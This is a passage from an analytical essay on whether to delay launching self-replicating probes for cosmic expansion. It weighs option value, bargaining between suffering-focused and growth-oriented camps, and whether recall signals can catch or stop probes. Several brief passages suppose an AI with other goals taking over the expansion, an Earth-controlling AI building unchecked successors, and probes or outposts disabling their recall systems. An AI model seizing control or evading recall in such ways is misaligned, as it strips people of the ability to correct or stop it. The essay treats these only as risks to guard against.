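If people learn nothing and the chance of expansion stays the same, r is 0 and q equals p. Waiting then prevents only the fraction f of the suffering, about one part in 5 billion for each year of delay. The growth-oriented side loses the same fraction of the good, because both sides are counting the same galaxies. This result holds for anyone who is time-neutral and thinks that suffering grows in proportion to the resources used.

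Someone who discounts the future steeply would value the delay itself, but would already care very little about suffering in distant galaxies.

If r is just 1 per cent, a century of waiting does about 550,000 times as much good as the loss of galaxies over that century does. A suffering reducer should therefore care very little about the length of the delay and a great deal about r and q. A short delay with a serious research programme is worth far more to her than a million years without any research.

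### What could change before launch

**Knowledge of sentience.** People don't know which programs can suffer, and it would be reckless to run trillions of copies of one before finding out. Tomasik thinks this kind of discovery could have unusually few downsides, since most people would want researchers to redesign a routine operation that causes suffering if they could do so without giving up much else. Still, knowing how suffering works also means knowing how to cause it, and better science could make simulated minds more realistic and so more able to feel pain. People also don't always act on what they know. Tomasik points out that many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

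Engineers could use the wait to test safeguards by building trial settlements in the Solar System and fixing what goes wrong. This is probably the most direct way to raise r. But a realistic trial needs inhabitants who can suffer, and so does a realistic simulation of one. A civilisation that ran a million trials of bad designs to find a good one could cause a lot of suffering before launching anything. A successful trial could also make people overconfident, because a settlement that goes well for a century with inspectors nearby is weak evidence about one left alone for a billion years.

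**Institutions.** Kovic wants serious governance of space and laments the near-total lack of progress on it in recent decades. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who analysed historical empires and concluded that a government can't work well if messages take more than about three months one way. Gottlieb estimates that the governable region extends about six light-months from its centre, while the nearest star is 4.2 light years away. If that's roughly right, no government on Earth could look after the welfare of people in another galaxy. A government's best chance to help them would be to decide, before the probes leave, what they may build.

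An authority with that power could also make things worse. If many groups launch probes of their own design, some settlements may be cruel and others kind. But if a single authority approves one design, any mistake it makes affects every settlement, and so does its malice if somebody cruel has taken it over.

People might come to care more about animals and digital minds, as they have about other groups they once ignored. Tomasik suggests that if preventing suffering is the most compelling moral view, a society that reflected carefully would see this. But he expects most of the power to go to those who keep developing technology, who will tend to be people eager to expand, rather than to those who reflect most carefully. Competition may also weaken concern for the powerless, since that concern does little to help a powerful group survive. He therefore doubts that later generations would make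 good use of a choice left open to them. A suffering reducer who expects her side to lose influence should prefer strong terms now to the hope of better terms later.

**Expansion might never happen.** If the wait has a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, it prevents 1 per cent of the expected suffering. This could easily be the largest benefit on the list. But the suffering-focused side would gain exactly as much as the growth-oriented side would lose, so this benefit is no reason for the growth-oriented side to agree. Much of the chance of a permanent wait would also come from catastrophes such as nuclear war, which suffering reducers have good reason to prevent.

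Making civilisation safer during the wait can also increase expected suffering. Suppose it raises the chance of surviving to expand from 90 to 91 per cent. The growth-oriented side benefits, but expected suffering rises by 1.1 per cent because expansion is more likely. The suffering-focused side then needs safeguards that cut suffering by at least as much to break even. A delay devoted entirely to survival could therefore leave that side worse off than an immediate launch, if it counts only suffering.

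### What a guarantee of welfare could mean

A literal guarantee that the new populations will fare well is far more than anyone could deliver. An exact version might allow people to launch once the total severe suffering the expansion would cause, across every conscious being it creates and for as long as it lasts, is within an agreed limit. That total has to include animals, simulated minds and suffering software as well as settlers, or it would miss most of what Tomasik fears.

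Call that total amount of severe suffering X. There are at least three ways to set the limit:

- **Certainty:** the chance that X is above zero must itself be zero.
- **A ceiling on probability:** the chance that X exceeds some amount L must be no more than ε.
- **A ceiling on the expected amount:** the average of X over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must be no more than M.

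Suppose expansion goes well except in one galaxy per million (a 99.9999 per cent success rate), where everyone suffers terribly. By Ord's rounded count there are 20 billion galaxies, so 20,000 of them would fail. If each has 50 billion stars and each star supports 10 billion people, the failed galaxies would contain about 10²⁵ people at any one time, more than a quadrillion times the present population of Earth.

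This isn't good enough for someone who demands certainty, or even for someone who would accept a 1 per cent chance that at least one galaxy fails. If galaxies fail independently, the chance that all 20 billion succeed is about 1 in 10⁸⁶⁸⁶. To bring the chance of any failure down to 1 per cent, the failure rate per galaxy would have to be one in 2 trillion.

Suppose instead that all the probes share one design, which has a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that ruins every galaxy. The expected number of failed galaxies is still 20,000, but almost certainly none will fail.

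| Standard | Each galaxy has its own one-in-a-million risk | One-in-a-million risk of a flaw that ruins them all |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of any failed galaxy | not met | not met |
| At most a 1% chance of any failed galaxy | not met | met |
| At most a 1% chance that more than 1 in 1,000 galaxies fail | met | met |
| At most 20,000 failed galaxies expected | met | met |

The second row is troubling because a ceiling on the chance of any failure would encourage the builders to stake everything on a single design. That makes a few failures less likely but makes a total disaster possible. A ceiling on the expected amount doesn't reward this, because it weights a disaster by its size.

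The best standard depends on which suffering-focused view a person holds. If she thinks no happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain amount, she'll want a limit on the chance of exceeding that amount, and 20,000 failed galaxies would very likely exceed it. If she thinks happiness can always outweigh suffering at some rate, she'll want a limit on expected suffering relative to the number of good lives created. For example, if she requires ten million good lives per terrible one, she would reject a failure rate of one galaxy per million but accept one per ten million, which would still leave 2,000 failed galaxies.

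A fixed ceiling on the expected total instead limits the size of the expansion. If the parties would accept an expected total of one failed galaxy, and one in a million fails, they can settle a million galaxies, which is 0.005 per cent of what the growth-oriented side wanted.

Any of these ceilings requires someone to estimate very small probabilities and someone else to accept the estimates. If engineers run a number of independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure, and nobody can run such trials on galaxies.

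The theory behind the safeguards could also be wrong. Suppose the parties are 99 per cent sure of the theory of consciousness they used to check the probes' software, and that if it's mistaken every settlement will be full of suffering. They should then expect 200 million failed galaxies on average, however carefully the engineers work. To meet a ceiling of 20,000, they would have to be 99.9999 per cent sure of the theory, and philosophers have rarely been that sure of anything about consciousness.

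### How certainty turns a delay into a ban

In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik compares expansion to Omelas, a joyful city in a story by Ursula K. Le Guin. The city's happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a dark room in abject misery. Tomasik thinks anyone who objects to Omelas should also have doubts about colonising space, because the real future will almost certainly contain a higher ratio of suffering to happiness than the city does. He says people should try to reduce the risk of terrible futures but can never make it low enough.

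If he's right, no launch could ever meet a standard of certainty. No number of tests can reduce a probability to zero, and a single miserable child in one of 20 billion galaxies would break the guarantee. Life on Earth has never met such a standard and couldn't now.

A growth-oriented person who signs such an agreement could lose far more than she expects if the certainty everyone is waiting for never comes. For the first few centuries she gives up one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies a year. But the galaxies keep receding, and after a billion years about 20 per cent of them are out of reach. If the launch never happens, she loses everything she hoped to gain from it.

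A strict condition that isn't quite impossible to meet can have nearly the same effect as an impossible one. If the chance of meeting it is 1 per cent each century, the average wait is 10,000 years, and a negligible share of galaxies is lost in that time. If the chance is one in 10 million each century, the average wait is a billion years. The two conditions might look alike on paper, since both would describe a high standard of safety. A growth-oriented negotiator should therefore want to know how likely civilisation is to pass the test, and who decides whether it has, before she takes comfort from the small yearly loss.

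Suffering reducers might reply that they want certainty and aren't to blame if nobody can provide it. Strict negative utilitarians can say this consistently, but then they should openly ask for a ban. A promise to wait for certainty gives the other side nothing in return for dropping its plans.

### Suffering that expansion might relieve

Growth-oriented people can also reply on the other side's own terms that there may already be suffering in space, which people who stay at home can't relieve. Ćirković points out that if humanity never leaves and eventually dies out, wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and on any other planets that have them. According to Alvarez, Kovic also lists among the moral risks of colonisation that settlers might find suffering aliens and do nothing to help. The philosopher David Pearce uses the term "cosmic rescue missions" for efforts to help.

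Tomasik likes the idea of rescuing suffering aliens but doesn't expect it to make up for the harm expansion would cause. Nobody has found aliens, and most of those that exist may be something like bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone, and others might not want to pay for the missions. He thinks expansion would increase suffering on balance even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and our descendants were determined to help them. Life on a planet uses so little of its star's energy that whatever the rescuers did with the rest would probably matter more than the rescue.

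He gives more weight to the possibility that someone else will colonise the galaxies if we don't. Suppose a human expansion would cause half a unit of suffering and an alien one would cause a whole unit, because humans are more compassionate than average. Let P be the chance that aliens would come if we stayed at home. The expected suffering from staying at home is then P units, so expansion is better whenever P is above 0.5.

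But humans might lose control of their own expansion. An AI with other goals might take over, or competition might change human values beyond recognition. Call the chance of this Q, and suppose that the result would be as bad as the alien expansion. The expected suffering from an expansion that starts on Earth is then

Q + 0.5(1 − Q)

If Q is 0.5, this comes to 0.75, so expansion is better only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik thinks it would be hard to be that confident about aliens, given that we see no sign of any.

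He also considers an AI that causes some other amount of suffering, h, and assumes that aliens are as likely to lose control to one as we are. With Q still at 0.5, expansion is better if P is greater than

(h + 0.5) / (h + 1)

If the AI causes no suffering, P has to be above 0.5, as in the first case. If h is 3, P has to be above 0.875. The worse such an AI would be, the more confident we need to be that aliens are coming.

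The weakest assumption is that humans would be the better colonists. Tomasik's two reasons for it are that humans are much more empathetic than most animals on Earth and that we tend to agree with our own society's morals. The second is a reason for us to prefer human colonists, but it's hardly evidence that they would cause less suffering. He admits that humans might do worse, because they would probably simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to feel pain as we understand it.

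The calculation is about whether to expand at all, and it is a stronger argument against a ban than against a delay. If rescue missions work, a ban would prevent all of them, while a century's delay would reduce the number of galaxies they can reach by only about one part in 55 million, although any animals in the remaining galaxies would have to wait a century longer.

Delay could increase suffering if aliens would settle some of the territory we gave up by waiting. Suppose they are expanding towards us and will meet us a billion light years away, so that each year of delay gives them about 1.5 parts in a billion of our territory. If they would cause one unit of suffering where we would cause 0.75, each year of delay raises the total suffering in the territory we would otherwise have settled by about one part in 2 billion. A suffering reducer who believed this would want the probes to leave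 early, other things being equal. But if a century of research could reduce the suffering in our settlements by even 1 per cent, she should still want to wait, because the research would prevent about 200,000 times as much suffering as the delay would add.

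## What cannot be undone once probes are launched

A century of research into suffering helps only if people can still act on what they learn. If they discover before launch that the probes' software feels pain, they can rewrite it. A warning sent a year after launch would take 99 years to catch up with probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

People who launch probes by mistake may be unable to stop them, whereas people who delay by mistake lose a few galaxies but can still launch later. *How to make the future better* suggests that we might want to delay widespread space settlement to keep our options open. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* counts widespread space settlement among the developments that could have extremely persistent effects.

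Waiting is also partly irreversible, because about three galaxies will drop out of reach this year and probes can't be sent to them later. If the ancient Greeks could have sent a probe to a galaxy that was about to become unreachable, a growth-oriented person might be glad if they had, even though ancient Greek morality would now prevail there. But nearly all the other galaxies will still be reachable in a century, so probes to them can be sent now or later.

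### What an open choice is worth

Economists have studied the same problem on a smaller scale, in decisions about whether to build on wild land. The classic papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting. The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is something to learn.

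Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with one piece of land and two periods. The owner can preserve or develop the land in either period, but she cannot undo development. At the start of the second period she learns which use is better.

Suppose she leaves the land alone for now, and that developing it later will turn out to be worth either 10 or −6, with equal chances, while preserving it is worth 0 (the figures are illustrative). If she has to settle on a plan today, she will plan to develop, because the average is 2. If she can decide after she learns the answer, she will develop in the good case and preserve in the bad one, for an average of 5. Being able to choose later is worth the difference of 3. In general it is worth

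E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Fisher shows that this can't be negative. Someone who chooses after learning can always do what she would have done anyway. The result doesn't depend on her being averse to risk.

The launch of probes fits the same model. Let q now stand for the chance that expansion turns out well, in which case it is worth 1. Otherwise it is worth −L. Launching now is worth q − (1 − q)L. Suppose that waiting would reveal which case is the true one, and would lose a fraction d of the value of a good expansion. People would then launch only in the good case, so waiting is worth q(1 − d). The gain from waiting is

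(1 − q)L − qd

The first term is the harm avoided and the second is the cost of the delay. Bernanke (1980) gives the same rule for firms in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, where a firm should make an irreversible investment only when waiting would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the value of learning from the value of waiting. If someone who would launch on today's evidence has already decided to wait, she gains (1 − d)(1 − q)L from learning. This gain, called the quasi-option value, is never negative. But it doesn't prove that she should wait, since the delay could lose more than the information is worth. To decide whether to wait, she should use the formula above, which subtracts the loss from delay.

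### The two sides work out the same sum

Suppose a growth-oriented person thinks expansion has a 90 per cent chance of turning out well, and that a bad expansion would be as bad as a good one would be good, so q is 0.9 and L is 1. Launching now is worth 0.8 to her. If a century of research would reveal whether expansion would turn out well, waiting is worth almost exactly 0.9. She gains 0.1 by waiting and loses about 0.000000016 from lost galaxies, roughly six million times less. By Ord's figures, the loss would equal the gain only after a delay of more than 600 million years.

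Research won't reveal the whole truth, but she would break even if it had only a one-in-six-million chance of exposing a bad plan in time.

False alarms are a much more serious problem for her than receding galaxies. Let s be the chance that the research stops a bad expansion and a the chance that it wrongly stops a good one. Her gain is then roughly

s(1 − q)L − aq − qd

With her figures, delaying the launch for research is worthwhile only if s, the share of bad expansions the research stops, is at least about nine times a, the share of good ones it stops. If the research stops half of the bad expansions but also 6 per cent of the good ones, she would have done better to launch at once.

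She might also think that a bad expansion would be worthless but not harmful. L is then 0, and she gains nothing by cancelling the expansion. Waiting helps her only if it lets people repair the plan. If they could always do so, she would gain (1 − q) − d, which is again about 0.1.

A suffering-focused person might agree that the chance of success is 90 per cent and that a good expansion is worth 1, but put L at 1,000. Launching now is then worth −99.1 to her. Waiting to find out whether expansion would go well is still worth almost 0.9, so she gains almost 100 by waiting. If she gives no weight to happiness, a good expansion is worth 0 to her, and she loses nothing from delay or false alarms.

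They also disagree about when to stop waiting. The growth-oriented person would launch as soon as the chance of a bad outcome fell below a half, while the suffering-focused person would wait until it fell below about one in a thousand. If the research put that chance at 5 per cent, the first would launch and the second would cancel. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 100 to the suffering-focused person only if someone who shares her threshold makes the choice, or if the research is conclusive enough that both thresholds lead to the same decision.

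The model also assumes that people learn more over time whatever they do, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. Research on consciousness may work like that, but people may have to found distant settlements to learn how they behave. That favors a small trial close to home. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would reach a star 10 light years away in 20 years, and its first report would arrive 10 years later, whereas a report from Andromeda would take millions of years.

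### Tomasik's objection

Tomasik's main objection to option value is that it depends on later people doing the right thing. He expects that if somebody discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most humans would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. People are typically more inclined to promote life and consciousness than to remove them, so he thinks suffering-focused values are on the losing side.

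*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, develops the complaint against a slightly different argument. This is the argument that we should prevent human extinction even if we aren't sure the future will be good, because our descendants can always shut everything down later. The post replies that a civilisation in a terrible state is unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect and then agree to stop, since a civilisation with both probably wouldn't be in such a state.

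Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz apply the point to space in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They think most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions about colonisation than we would. People good enough to call off an expansion for moral reasons would probably have carried it out fairly well. Lukas Gloor, whom the Forum post quotes, says that if we rely on later reflection, people will follow suffering-focused morality in the case where it is least needed.

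Suppose, using invented figures, that careful and careless people are equally likely to be in charge when the probes leave. If they launched without further thought, careful people would cause a disaster 2 per cent of the time and careless people 30 per cent, so the overall risk would be 16 per cent. If everyone waited, and the careful people learned enough to avoid every disaster while the careless people ignored the research, the risk would fall only to 15 per cent. If the wait also raised the chance that careless people were in charge from 50 to 55 per cent, the risk would be 16.5 per cent, higher than if nobody had waited.

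This is a strong objection to relying on delay alone, but it doesn't refute the case for delay. For a growth-oriented person with L at 1, even that one-point reduction is worth about 650,000 times what a century's delay loses in galaxies. But the suffering-focused person should be disappointed, because the delay leaves fifteen-sixteenths of the danger in place. She would do better to use her bargaining power to get safeguards that still work when careless people are in charge.

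The extinction argument also differs from the bargain because keeping the option of shutting down later requires civilisation to survive, which leaves open every terrible future it might create. Postponing a launch adds no such danger unless the people in charge get worse, and those who would decide today may be no more careful than their successors. The same Forum post quotes a passage that supports delay. According to the passage, if settlement begins before enough collective moral reflection, the vast distances between the resulting civilisations could make it much harder for them to cooperate on preventing suffering, or on any other moral priority.

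Gloor concedes that option value still counts for quite a lot. Our descendants will know more about the world and may discover considerations that change how we think about the worst outcomes. They may decide, for instance, that failing to act is more dangerous than we thought. Some risk would remain for them to reduce even after long and careful reflection. Tomasik suggests that extra concessions could compensate suffering reducers for the risk they take by waiting. The parties could also write the test for launching into the agreement at the start, which would give later people less freedom to choose badly if they kept to it.

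### Can a signal catch a probe?

The model assumes that a launch is final. Whether that is true depends on whether an order to stop could overtake the probe, and on what the probe would do when it arrived.

Start with space that isn't expanding, which is a good approximation within our galaxy. A probe leaves at speed v, and home sends a signal T years later at the speed of light, c. After t years the probe has travelled vt and the signal has travelled c(t − T). The signal catches the probe when these are equal, which happens at

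t = cT / (c − v)

If v is 0.99c and T is one year, t is 1/0.01, or 100 years after launch. By then the probe is 99 light years away and has already reached any target closer than that.

The expansion of space puts a limit on how late the signal can leave. Assume, as Ord does, that the probe maintains a constant fraction of the speed of light. On his map of today's universe, light sent now can cover another 16.5 billion light years. By the time light has covered a distance x on the map, the probe has covered (v/c)x. If home sends its signal after light has already covered a distance y, the signal is at x − y. It catches the probe when

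x = y / (1 − v/c)

But x can't exceed 16.5 billion light years, so y must be less than (1 − v/c) × 16.5 billion light years. For delays that are short by cosmic standards, light covers about one light year of the map per year, so y is also roughly the number of years during which people at home can still change their minds.

Ord doesn't give the figures below. They are calculations from the two formulas and his value for the range of light.

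| Speed of the probe | When a signal sent after one year catches it | Distance from home when caught | Last date for a signal that can catch the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 2 years after launch | 1 light year | over 8 billion years after launch |
| 0.8c | 5 years | 4 light years | over 3 billion years |
| 0.99c | 100 years | 99 light years | about 165 million years |
| 0.9999c | 10,000 years | 9,999 light years | about 1.65 million years |

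At up to 0.8c, an order sent within a year would catch the probe before it reached the nearest star. At 0.9999c, the probe would have settled a fair part of the Milky Way by the time the order caught it, if it had stopped along the way. A signal sent on the last possible date, given in the last column, would catch only the farthest probes, after they had passed almost everything. By the time an order sent after 100 million years caught up with probes travelling at 0.99c, they would have reached more than a fifth of all the galaxies they could ever reach.

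Probes that coast the whole way, like Armstrong and Sandberg's, are easier to catch because they slow down. A coasting probe launched at 0.99c would travel about 13 per cent less far than light can. Home could therefore wait about 2 billion years, instead of 165 million, before sending the last signal that could catch it. For a probe launched at 0.9999c, the limit would be over 200 million years.

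In space that isn't expanding, if an order sent at light speed T years after launch doesn't overtake the probe, it still reaches the target less than T years after the probe does. For a target 10 light years away, a probe travelling at 0.99c arrives after 10.1 years, and an order sent one year after launch arrives after 11. A probe instructed to do nothing for its first year there would get the order in time. A pause of a century would give the senders a century after launch to reconsider. Distant galaxies would require a longer pause because the expansion of space increases the order's delay, and at the very edge of the reachable universe no pause would be long enough.

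Supervising probes is harder than recalling them, because people on Earth must first hear what went wrong. Ord points out that a craft can travel at most about 8.25 billion light years, half as far as light can reach, if it or its signals are to get back to Earth. That sphere contains only an eighth of the affectable universe. For people on Earth to receive a report and send an order in reply, the probe, the report and the order must each cross the distance, so the limit is 5.5 billion light years even for probes that travel at almost the speed of light. Only one in 27 of the affectable universe's galaxies is that close. People on Earth could still send orders to many of the others, but without first hearing how those settlements had turned out.

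Ord thinks that neighbouring groups of galaxies would have time for hundreds of exchanges before expansion cuts them off, and that civilisation should use this time to set each outpost on a good course. Once the groups are cut off, a disaster could no longer spread from one to the next, but nobody outside could stop a cruel settlement.

### Whether the probes would obey

Physics sets two firm limits on undoing a launch. A probe moving at nearly the speed of light will reach nearby targets before a late order does, and an order sent after a certain date can never catch the frontier. Neither limit is very restrictive for a civilisation that travels at half the speed of light and changes its mind within a few thousand years. The remaining obstacles, in design and politics, look harder to overcome.

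A recalled probe probably couldn't come home, since it carries fuel for only one stop. At most, it could fly on and build nothing, or destroy itself. It would also have to keep its receiver on to get the recall signal. If the probe were receding at 0.99c, a radio signal from home would arrive with its wavelength stretched about fourteen times, so its designers would have to plan the receiver for that before launch.

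The next difficulty is that every machine that copies itself also has to copy the instruction to obey. Ord puts the number of stars in the affectable universe at 10²¹ or more, so settling them all would take at least that many copies. Suppose one copy in a million had a fault in its recall system, and each copy went through six independent checks that each missed one fault in a thousand. The expected number of faulty copies that passed all six checks would be about 0.001. Random errors therefore look manageable, provided the checks are independent. If the checks shared a blind spot, a fault could get past all six.

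A single machine that ignores an order to stop could keep the expansion going, because it will go on copying itself after the others have stopped. JordanStone quotes the novelist Charlie Stross on a similar danger, a probe built to wipe out other civilisations: "it only has to happen once". JordanStone thinks the first trips to other stars may begin a self-propagating expansion. Launching every probe directly from home, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, would help, because each galaxy would then be only one launch away from the original instructions. Within a galaxy, though, the machines would still have to copy themselves from star to star.

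Somebody might also change the instructions on purpose. Tomasik reports the researcher Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI with undisputed control of Earth might fear competition from extraterrestrials, and so hurry to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared its goals. The same pressure could lead the managers of a distant outpost to remove a recall system because it slowed them down or because a rival might exploit it. Anyone who could forge the recall order could halt the entire expansion.

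Settlers are the hardest case. Before anyone lives in a place, an order to stop would sacrifice only machinery. Once people live there, it might mean having no more children, or shutting down the computers they live in. The settlers would have their own interests and probably their own government, and most might have good lives. They could refuse, and it isn't clear that they would be wrong to. Ord thinks that the values of a civilisation spread over billions of years could drift so far that we might say new civilisations had replaced it. He doesn't know whether that would generally be for the best. Settlers whose values had changed that much may see no reason to obey a message from Earth. Even if they obeyed promptly, that could not undo suffering that had already happened.

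People who favour growth have their own reason to want a working recall system. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a whole galactic civilisation is a wish to end astronomical suffering. If the only way to stop a horrific settlement were to destroy everything around it, some compassionate person might eventually try. A recall system that could switch off only that settlement would be much safer.

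### Probes slow enough to overtake

If nobody can be sure that the probes will follow their instructions, the civilization launching them could send them slowly enough for a faster ship to catch them. That ship could replace a bad probe with a better one, or reach the destination first and prepare to stop it. Proponents like this approach because it starts expansion without giving up control.

Sending the whole fleet much more slowly than it could travel gives up a lot of territory. If ships can reach 0.99c, sending the probes at 0.9c gives up 25 per cent of the galaxies, and sending them at 0.5c gives up 87 per cent. If the probes are only 1 per cent slower than the ships, they lose about 3 per cent of the galaxies, and a ship could catch the frontier if it left within about 165 million years.

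However, a delay of 165 million years would also lose about 3 per cent of the galaxies, because a probe slow enough for a later ship to overtake arrives no sooner than that ship would. If people at home want to be able to overtake a probe bound for Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, for 10,000 years after its launch, they have to limit its speed. A ship at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take about 2,525,000 years, so the probe must take at least 2,535,000, which limits it to 98.6 per cent. For the nearest star, keeping the option open for even a century limits the probe to 4 per cent.

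For the growth-oriented side, the only advantage over an ordinary delay is that the slow probes are already on their way if civilisation at home collapses or loses interest in space. Even a 1 per cent chance that the wait would become permanent makes this insurance worth far more than the galaxies lost in a century. But the suffering-focused side would be worse off, because a collapse at home would leave nobody to send the faster ship.

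Signals are a better way of keeping control, provided that the probes obey them. Probes with a top speed of half the speed of light don't have to slow down, because a signal travels twice as fast and can catch them. The home civilization could launch them today with orders to build nothing until they receive permission, and spend the next century deciding. Permission sent at the end of that century would overtake every probe bound for a target more than 100 light years away, and probes with nearer targets would wait less than a century after arriving. The growth-oriented side would therefore lose no galaxies and almost no time.

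The two sides would still have to agree on what a probe should do if it never receives a signal. If it stops by default, a catastrophe on Earth before anyone sends permission would leave every galaxy empty, even if nothing was wrong with the plan. If it proceeds by default, the same catastrophe would let every probe start building, including any with the flaw people had been waiting to rule out.

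## When both sides gain from the bargain, and whether it can be kept

Whatever the two sides decided about silent probes, they would have to trust each other for a very long time. Neither side should take that risk unless the agreement offers it clearly more than refusing would. The terms depend heavily on what each side expects to get without a deal, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point.

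### Why settle for a share?

Tomasik explains the gains from compromise with an imaginary contest between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would give up most wild habitats to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of controlling the whole future. If each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the contest has an expected value of 50 for each side.

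Both sides can do better by settling. The ecologists care more about variety and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least, and each side might score the result at about 60.

Both sides gain from the bargain because both have diminishing returns. Each satisfies its most important wishes first, so the first half of control is worth more to it than the second. Someone with increasing returns would rather gamble than split. Tomasik imagines a person who thinks the value of a happy brain grows as the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the value, so she would prefer an even chance at everything. If two sides value every galaxy equally and can't both use the same one, neither gains by splitting them, because a sure two-thirds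 of the galaxies is worth exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of all of them.

The terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance, they would refuse any deal they scored below 80. Tomasik chooses among the deals both sides would accept using a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains. With the curve Tomasik assumes for the possible compromises, the ecologists score about 88 and the welfarists about 34. He admits that this amounts to "might makes right", but sees no way around it.

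Another reason to settle doesn't depend on diminishing returns. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* that rivals can nearly always find a deal they both prefer to fighting, because fighting uses up resources. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Opponents of cosmic expansion could fight it with lawsuits, boycotts or sabotage, and its supporters would have to spend resources to defeat them.

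### A worked bargain

Let p now stand for the chance that the growth-oriented side prevails if there is no deal. For simplicity, assume that it would launch at once without safeguards if it won, that nobody would ever launch if it lost, and that the struggle itself harms neither side. The growth-oriented side scores an immediate expansion as 1, and the suffering-focused side scores it as −100. Both score no expansion as 0. Without a deal, the growth-oriented side's expected score is p, and the suffering-focused side's is −100p.

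Under the deal, expansion goes ahead after a wait that loses a fraction f of its value and cuts the expected suffering by a fraction r. The growth-oriented side then gets 1 − f, so it should accept if f is less than 1 − p. The suffering-focused side gets −100(1 − r), so it should accept if r is more than 1 − p. Both gain if

f < 1 − p < r

The middle term is the chance of stopping expansion, which the suffering-focused side gives up by signing.

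Suppose p is 0.9 and the parties agree to wait a million years. By Ord's figures, the wait loses about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, so the growth-oriented side gets 0.9998 instead of 0.9. If research done in that time cuts expected suffering by 40 per cent, the suffering-focused side gets about −60 instead of −90, and both sides are much better off. Even someone whose returns increase with the square of the resources would accept the wait, since the square of 0.9998 is 0.9996, which is well above 0.9.

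Tomasik thinks there is only "some small chance" that suffering reducers could prevent space colonisation, but even a small chance can justify conceding a long delay. If the chance is one in a million, the growth-oriented side should accept a delay of up to about 5,500 years, because it would lose less than a millionth of the galaxies. For the suffering-focused side to gain, the delay needs to cut suffering by only a little more than a millionth.

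The stronger the suffering-focused side is, the more it should demand. For example, if it has an even chance of stopping expansion, it should refuse any deal that doesn't at least halve the expected suffering, however long the delay.

The two sides may also disagree about p. In Fearon's example, if both people are sure they would win the fight, each expects to gain $80 after costs, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Overconfidence on the growth-oriented side is less of a problem for the delay bargain. If that side puts p at 0.999 when it is really 0.9, it should still accept a wait of up to 5.5 million years. Overconfidence among suffering reducers is a bigger problem, because if they wrongly believe they have an even chance of stopping expansion, they will turn down a 40 per cent cut in suffering that they ought to accept.

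### When one side should refuse

If the growth-oriented side is certain to prevail, 1 − p is zero and even a day's delay is a loss. That side owes its opponents nothing for dropping an opposition that couldn't have succeeded. It might still settle to avoid the struggle itself. If opponents were sure to lose but could hold up the launch in court for 50 years, it should be willing to wait 40. It might also want the research for its own sake, but then it would wait without a bargain.

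If nobody would learn anything by waiting, the suffering-focused side should refuse a million-year delay. It would get −99.98 instead of −90, because it would have given up a 10 per cent chance of preventing the whole expansion. Waiting a billion years would lose 20 per cent of the galaxies and improve its result to −80, but the growth-oriented side would get only 0.8 and would refuse. Since both sides' results depend on the same galaxies, any delay long enough for the suffering-focused side to accept is too long for the growth-oriented side.

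Delay can split a yes-or-no question by giving one side the early years and the other side the rest, but the early years are worth almost nothing to either of them. Fearon discusses other disputes that seem impossible to divide, such as the one over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns.

The growth-oriented side should refuse if the wait is too dangerous. If each year of waiting adds a one-in-a-million risk of never expanding, the chance of expanding after a million years is only 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without a deal. At that risk, the longest wait it should accept is about 105,000 years. At one in 10,000 a year, the limit is about 1,050 years. The side that secured a 5,500-year delay with a one-in-a-million chance of stopping expansion would secure only one year if each year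 of waiting carried a one-in-a-million risk.

Someone who counted only suffering would see the danger as an advantage, because a 63 per cent chance that nobody ever launches would improve her result from −60 to about −22. The growth-oriented side therefore shouldn't leave her in charge of keeping civilisation safe during the wait.

### What the winners could pay

Tomasik calls waiting plausibly Kaldor-Hicks efficient, which implies only that the winners could compensate the losers. In the failed bargain where nobody learns anything, the growth-oriented side gains nearly 0.1 and the suffering-focused side loses about 10, so the suffering-focused side has no reason to agree unless someone actually compensates it. With large enough concessions, waiting might become what Tomasik calls Pareto efficient, leaving nobody worse off.

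In the example, the growth-oriented side can compensate the other side if safeguards cut expected suffering by more than 10 per cent while reducing the value of expansion by less than 10 per cent. Safeguards would probably do both if most of the suffering came from carelessness, but they might not if software that feels pain were far more useful than software that doesn't.

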